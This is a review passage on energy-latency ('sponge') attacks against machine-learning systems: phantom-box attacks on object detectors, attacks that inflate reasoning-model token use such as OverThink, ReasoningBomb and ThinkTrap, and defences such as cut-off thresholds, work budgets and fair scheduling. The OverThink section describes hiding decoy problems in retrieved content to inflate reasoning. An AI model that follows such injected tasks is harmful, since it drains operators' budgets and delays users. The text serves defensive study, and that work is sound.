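Object detectors have a weakness that does not depend on zeros. They often propose many overlapping boxes around the same object, then keep the best box and discard the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. In common versions of this step, the number of comparisons between boxes can grow roughly with the square of the number of boxes.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, designed a single change that can be added to any image to make the detector report large numbers of objects that aren't there. The extra boxes around these phantom objects slow down the filtering step, but the detector still finds the real objects. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos, the team first tried and failed to make the detector's neural network need more resources to run. A later attack, *Overload* (2023), increased the processing time of a single image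 by up to ten times on a small computer of the kind used in edge devices.

*Latency NMS Attacks*, by Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and colleagues, questions whether such attacks matter in practice. The researchers used an evaluation framework called EVADE to test four attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 detectors from the YOLO family, and considered seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not produce the claimed delays or transfer to other models, and the delays they did cause stayed within the limits of the applications considered.

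Gu and colleagues explain that the models limit how many boxes reach the filter. The maximum is 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for the newer YOLOv8. With these limits, an attack causes a delay of less than 100 milliseconds when a GPU does the filtering. On a CPU, an attack could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 by less than half a second.

EVADE's hardware findings are partly indirect, because the researchers timed the filter with artificial sets of boxes and did not run every attack on every platform. One of their proposed defences limits only how many boxes leave the filter, which doesn't reduce the work inside it. Still, the evaluation gives good reason to doubt that these attacks would seriously delay a recent YOLO model running on a GPU. Older models that filter boxes on a CPU remain more exposed.

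## Defences and later attacks

The box limits in YOLO detectors cap how much computation a single image can cause. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a similar cap for neural networks in general. Before deployment, the operator measures how much energy or time the model uses on each of a set of ordinary inputs, then sets a threshold. If a request exceeds it, the system stops processing and returns an error message.

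### A worked cut-off threshold

The sponge paper gives no rule for choosing the threshold and did not test the defence, but its simulated results for the 2016 English–German model show what it could achieve. Ordinary 15-character inputs used 1,572 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of 302. One common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations above the average:

1,571.59 + 3 × 301.69 ≈ 2,477 mJ

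A sponge example used 48,446 millijoules without a limit, 30.8 times the ordinary amount. This limit would stop it after about 5 percent of that energy and keep every request to at most about 1.6 times the ordinary average. An attacker would then need about 20 times as many requests to waste the same energy.

The energy threshold limits the damage but does not identify attacks. Random text used 2,476 millijoules on average, almost exactly the limit, and its energy use varied a lot, so only some random strings would get through. For image models, a threshold saves almost no energy because sponge images used so little extra.

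The defence also refuses some legitimate requests. If the energy use of ordinary inputs followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed the limit. The real proportion could be higher, since a few ordinary sentences have unusually long translations.

Input length makes a threshold harder to set. On the Winograd pronoun task, the same rule applied to 15-character inputs gives a threshold of 537 millijoules, but ordinary 50-character inputs used 717 on average. An operator would therefore need a separate threshold for each input length. A single threshold high enough for the longest permitted input would let short attack inputs use much more energy than ordinary inputs of the same length without exceeding it.

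A stopped request has already used energy, and the user gets no result. If an honest user retries, the system wastes the same energy again.

### Request limits and real-time systems

A cut-off threshold also makes request limits much more effective, because request limits alone still let through requests that use a lot of energy. On the English–German model, ten ordinary translations use about 16 joules, while ten sponge examples use about 484. With the cut-off threshold, ten requests use at most about 25 joules.

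Shumailov and colleagues expect a threshold to be enough against many attacks meant to drain a battery. It isn't enough for the vision system of a self-driving car, because an error message contains no information about what is on the road. They recommend designing such systems for worst-case performance, so that they process even the most demanding input in time, and adding a fallback where necessary. Draft safety standards at the time called for a car unable to interpret its surroundings to slow to a stop in its lane while alerting the driver.

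A fallback makes the failure safer, but an attacker who can trigger it repeatedly can still keep the car from going anywhere. The paper also recommends using sponge examples in routine safety testing, since inputs that take a lot of energy or time to process can occur by accident.

### Attacks on reasoning models

Large language models generate text one token at a time, like the translation models, so an attacker can again raise the cost by making the output longer. Reasoning models offer more scope for this because they write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

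cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the average cost of processing one token. A short question can therefore be expensive if it leads to a long chain of reasoning. The formula is only a first approximation, because each new token takes more work as the text before it grows.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) studies applications that retrieve web pages, documents or code for a reasoning model to use. The attacker hides an unrelated, time-consuming problem in that material. The model works on the problem and then answers the user's question correctly, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack. The attack increased reasoning tokens 13-fold on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and up to 46-fold on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. SQuAD questions normally need little reasoning, which probably helps explain the larger ratio.

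Although Mathematical Olympiad problems are hard for people, the models used fewer than half as many reasoning tokens on them as on one type of simple puzzle. Kumar and colleagues also report that newer models used up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as older ones, which makes the attack more costly for its victims.

In OverThink, unlike in the original sponge attack, an innocent user sends the request, so limiting how many requests the attacker can send doesn't help. The application's operator usually pays for the extra tokens.

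Liu and colleagues' attack, ReasoningBomb, trains a language model to write short, natural-looking questions that cause long reasoning. The original black-box search had to wait for the victim model's replies, so it slowed down as it found inputs that took longer to process. ReasoningBomb avoids this slowdown by predicting the length of the reasoning from a model's internal activations, which takes about the same time for every question.

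The researchers tested the questions on seven open models and three commercial ones, Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all of which have since been superseded. The models produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. The paper also reports an amplification of 286.7, which is the output length divided by the input length. By that measure, a 10-token question with a 1,000-token answer has an amplification of 100 without any attack. The six- to sevenfold increase is therefore the figure to compare with the 30-fold increase in translation.

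Although the ratio is smaller, a cut-off threshold is harder to set for reasoning models than for short translations because some legitimate questions need very long reasoning. The average attack response was also well below the 32,000-token limit that Liu and colleagues used in a simulation of a busy server. In that simulation, hostile requests made up 10 percent of traffic but took 64.3 percent of the computing time, which roughly halved the throughput for everyone else.

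That share implies that each hostile request took about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one. If it had taken 6.5 times as much, matching the average increase in tokens, the share would have been about 42 percent. The simulation therefore seems to describe a more vulnerable case than average.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for 20-token inputs that produce long replies, using only the length of each reply as the score. They tested eight models through public interfaces and counted a reply of more than 4,000 tokens as a success. Finding a successful input cost about 2 to 44 US cents in their examples. Their search generally led to longer replies than the genetic algorithm from the sponge paper, but the genetic algorithm did better on Llama 3.2 when the search budget was very small.

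The inputs were usually much less effective on other models, just as sponge examples had been on unfamiliar translators. Inputs built for one DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, but they worked better on models fine-tuned on the same data.

ThinkTrap reports that throughput fell to as little as 1 percent of normal in tests on the researchers' own servers. The abstract gives this figure directly after describing tests on commercial services, where the researchers sent only a limited number of queries and measured output length.

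In one private test, a server with four older consumer graphics cards received ten attack requests per minute. Each request took about four minutes, so about 40 were in progress at once. The server began to run out of memory after about 80 requests. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made little difference. Only a limit of 128 tokens kept the service stable, but that is too short for many useful answers.

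### Do other users have to wait?

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that most attacks of this kind have little effect on other users of a modern server. They ran a small language model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving such models, and made 50 to 75 percent of the requests hostile. Other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for the first token of a reply and about 7 percent longer for each later token.

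They attribute this to continuous batching. Older servers processed a group of requests together and waited for the longest one to finish before starting the next group. With continuous batching, the server updates the group after every token, so a new request can start as soon as any other request finishes. A very long request occupies one place in the group but does not delay the rest.

In their analysis, if the server has spare capacity and enough memory, a hostile request adds at most

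T / B

to another user's expected wait for a first token, where T is the time needed to read the hostile input and B is the number of places in the group. If T is 100 milliseconds and B is 16, the extra wait is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile output does not appear in the formula.

The condition about memory matters because a server has to store data for every token of each request in progress. When this store, called the key-value cache, fills up, new requests have to wait, and the server may interrupt requests it has already started. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to fill the cache, but their results show that some older attacks can fill it too. The table gives the average wait for a first token, in seconds, under two of these attacks. SGLang is another program for serving language models.

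| Model | No attack, vLLM | LoopLLM, vLLM | ExtendAttack, vLLM | LoopLLM, SGLang | ExtendAttack, SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 12.65 | 6.74 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 267.30 | 174.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 1.97 | 57.53 |

A wait of 10 seconds, let alone four minutes, is a serious failure for an interactive service, so the conclusion that the older attacks have only a minor effect is too broad. It holds while the server has spare memory, and holds better for vLLM than for SGLang, which reserves memory in advance for the expected output. More hardware also helps. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight GPUs, even their own attack stopped working at the strength they tested.

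Shumailov and colleagues made Azure take several seconds to reply, but they measured only the delay to their own requests. The commercial tests of ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb measured output length. These experiments show that an attacker can make a live service do much more work per request, but none measured whether other customers waited longer. Researchers have good reason not to test this, since a successful experiment would disrupt a public service. Wang and colleagues did not attack live services.

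Extra computation can do harm even when other users notice nothing. A provider that charges a flat subscription has to pay for it, and in the OverThink attack an innocent user waits longer for a response. A battery-powered device may have no other users to protect, but the extra computation still drains its battery.

### When extra work becomes a failure

Gu and colleagues argue that the amplification factor alone doesn't determine whether an attack will make a service fail. Failure also depends on the attacked stage's share of the total response time, the time left before the deadline, and whether existing limits stop the attack early. Delays can build up in a queue or spread through shared hardware, and the system's fallback determines what happens when an answer is late.

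A simple calculation shows why the first two matter. Suppose a system normally takes T milliseconds, has a deadline of D, and spends s milliseconds in the stage under attack. If the other stages are unaffected, the system misses its deadline when the amplification factor exceeds

1 + (D − T) / s

If T is 50 ms, D is 100 ms and s is 10 ms, the attacker needs to slow the stage down by a factor of more than 6. If s is 40 ms instead, the factor only needs to be more than 2.25. A small percentage increase in the running time of a slow stage can therefore add more delay than a large percentage increase in a fast one.

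### Limiting work before it starts

As a general defence, Gu and colleagues recommend work budgets, which limit how much work enters a computationally intensive stage. They distinguish this from limiting the stage's output. For example, limiting the number of boxes that leave an object detector's filter protects later stages but may not reduce the filter's own work.

For language models, a limit on output tokens limits both the energy use and the delay of generating a response, because each token requires another pass through the model. It doesn't limit the work of reading a long input. The limit must also count hidden reasoning tokens, since limiting only the visible answer would not prevent most of the computation caused by an attack like ReasoningBomb.

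An operator can instruct a model to be brief or train it to reason more concisely. Both methods can reduce the average amount of computation, but neither enforces a budget, so the model may still exceed the intended length, especially when an attacker is trying to make it do so. Gu and colleagues find that only a limit enforced by the software running the model guarantees a maximum.

An enforced limit also works when an attack goes undetected. This is a considerable advantage, because 98.4 percent of ReasoningBomb's attacks got past a detector that checked both the question and the response. However, legitimate users may get incomplete answers to difficult questions. Wang and colleagues found that none of the attacks they tried increased the average wait on a Llama 3.1 model with a strict length limit, but they consider such limits a poor long-term solution because many applications need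 long outputs.

Fair scheduling is a less drastic defence. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, then moves it behind the other waiting requests. This kept the service running when one user attacked it, but it slowed legitimate long answers, and an attacker with many accounts could still congest the queue. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the memory that each customer can use across all accounts, which would address attacks from multiple accounts if the provider can tell which accounts belong together.

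Separate limits can also miss an attack spread over several stages. An AI agent may call a model many times to complete one task, and every call can stay within its token limit while the total computation becomes very large. Gu and colleagues therefore call for a budget that covers the whole task as well as each stage.

### Official classifications

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues noted that a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning mentioned availability but gave no examples of attacks. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists energy-latency attacks as a separate category, NISTAML.014.

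Shumailov and colleagues, with Microsoft, added sponge examples to the MITRE catalogue now called ATLAS, which names them under "Resource-Intensive Queries" (AML.T0034.001). Liu and colleagues also place their attack under "Unbounded Consumption", a category in the 2025 list of major security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. That category includes financial loss as well as denial of service, so it fits attacks like OverThink, where the application can keep giving correct answers while its operator's costs rise.
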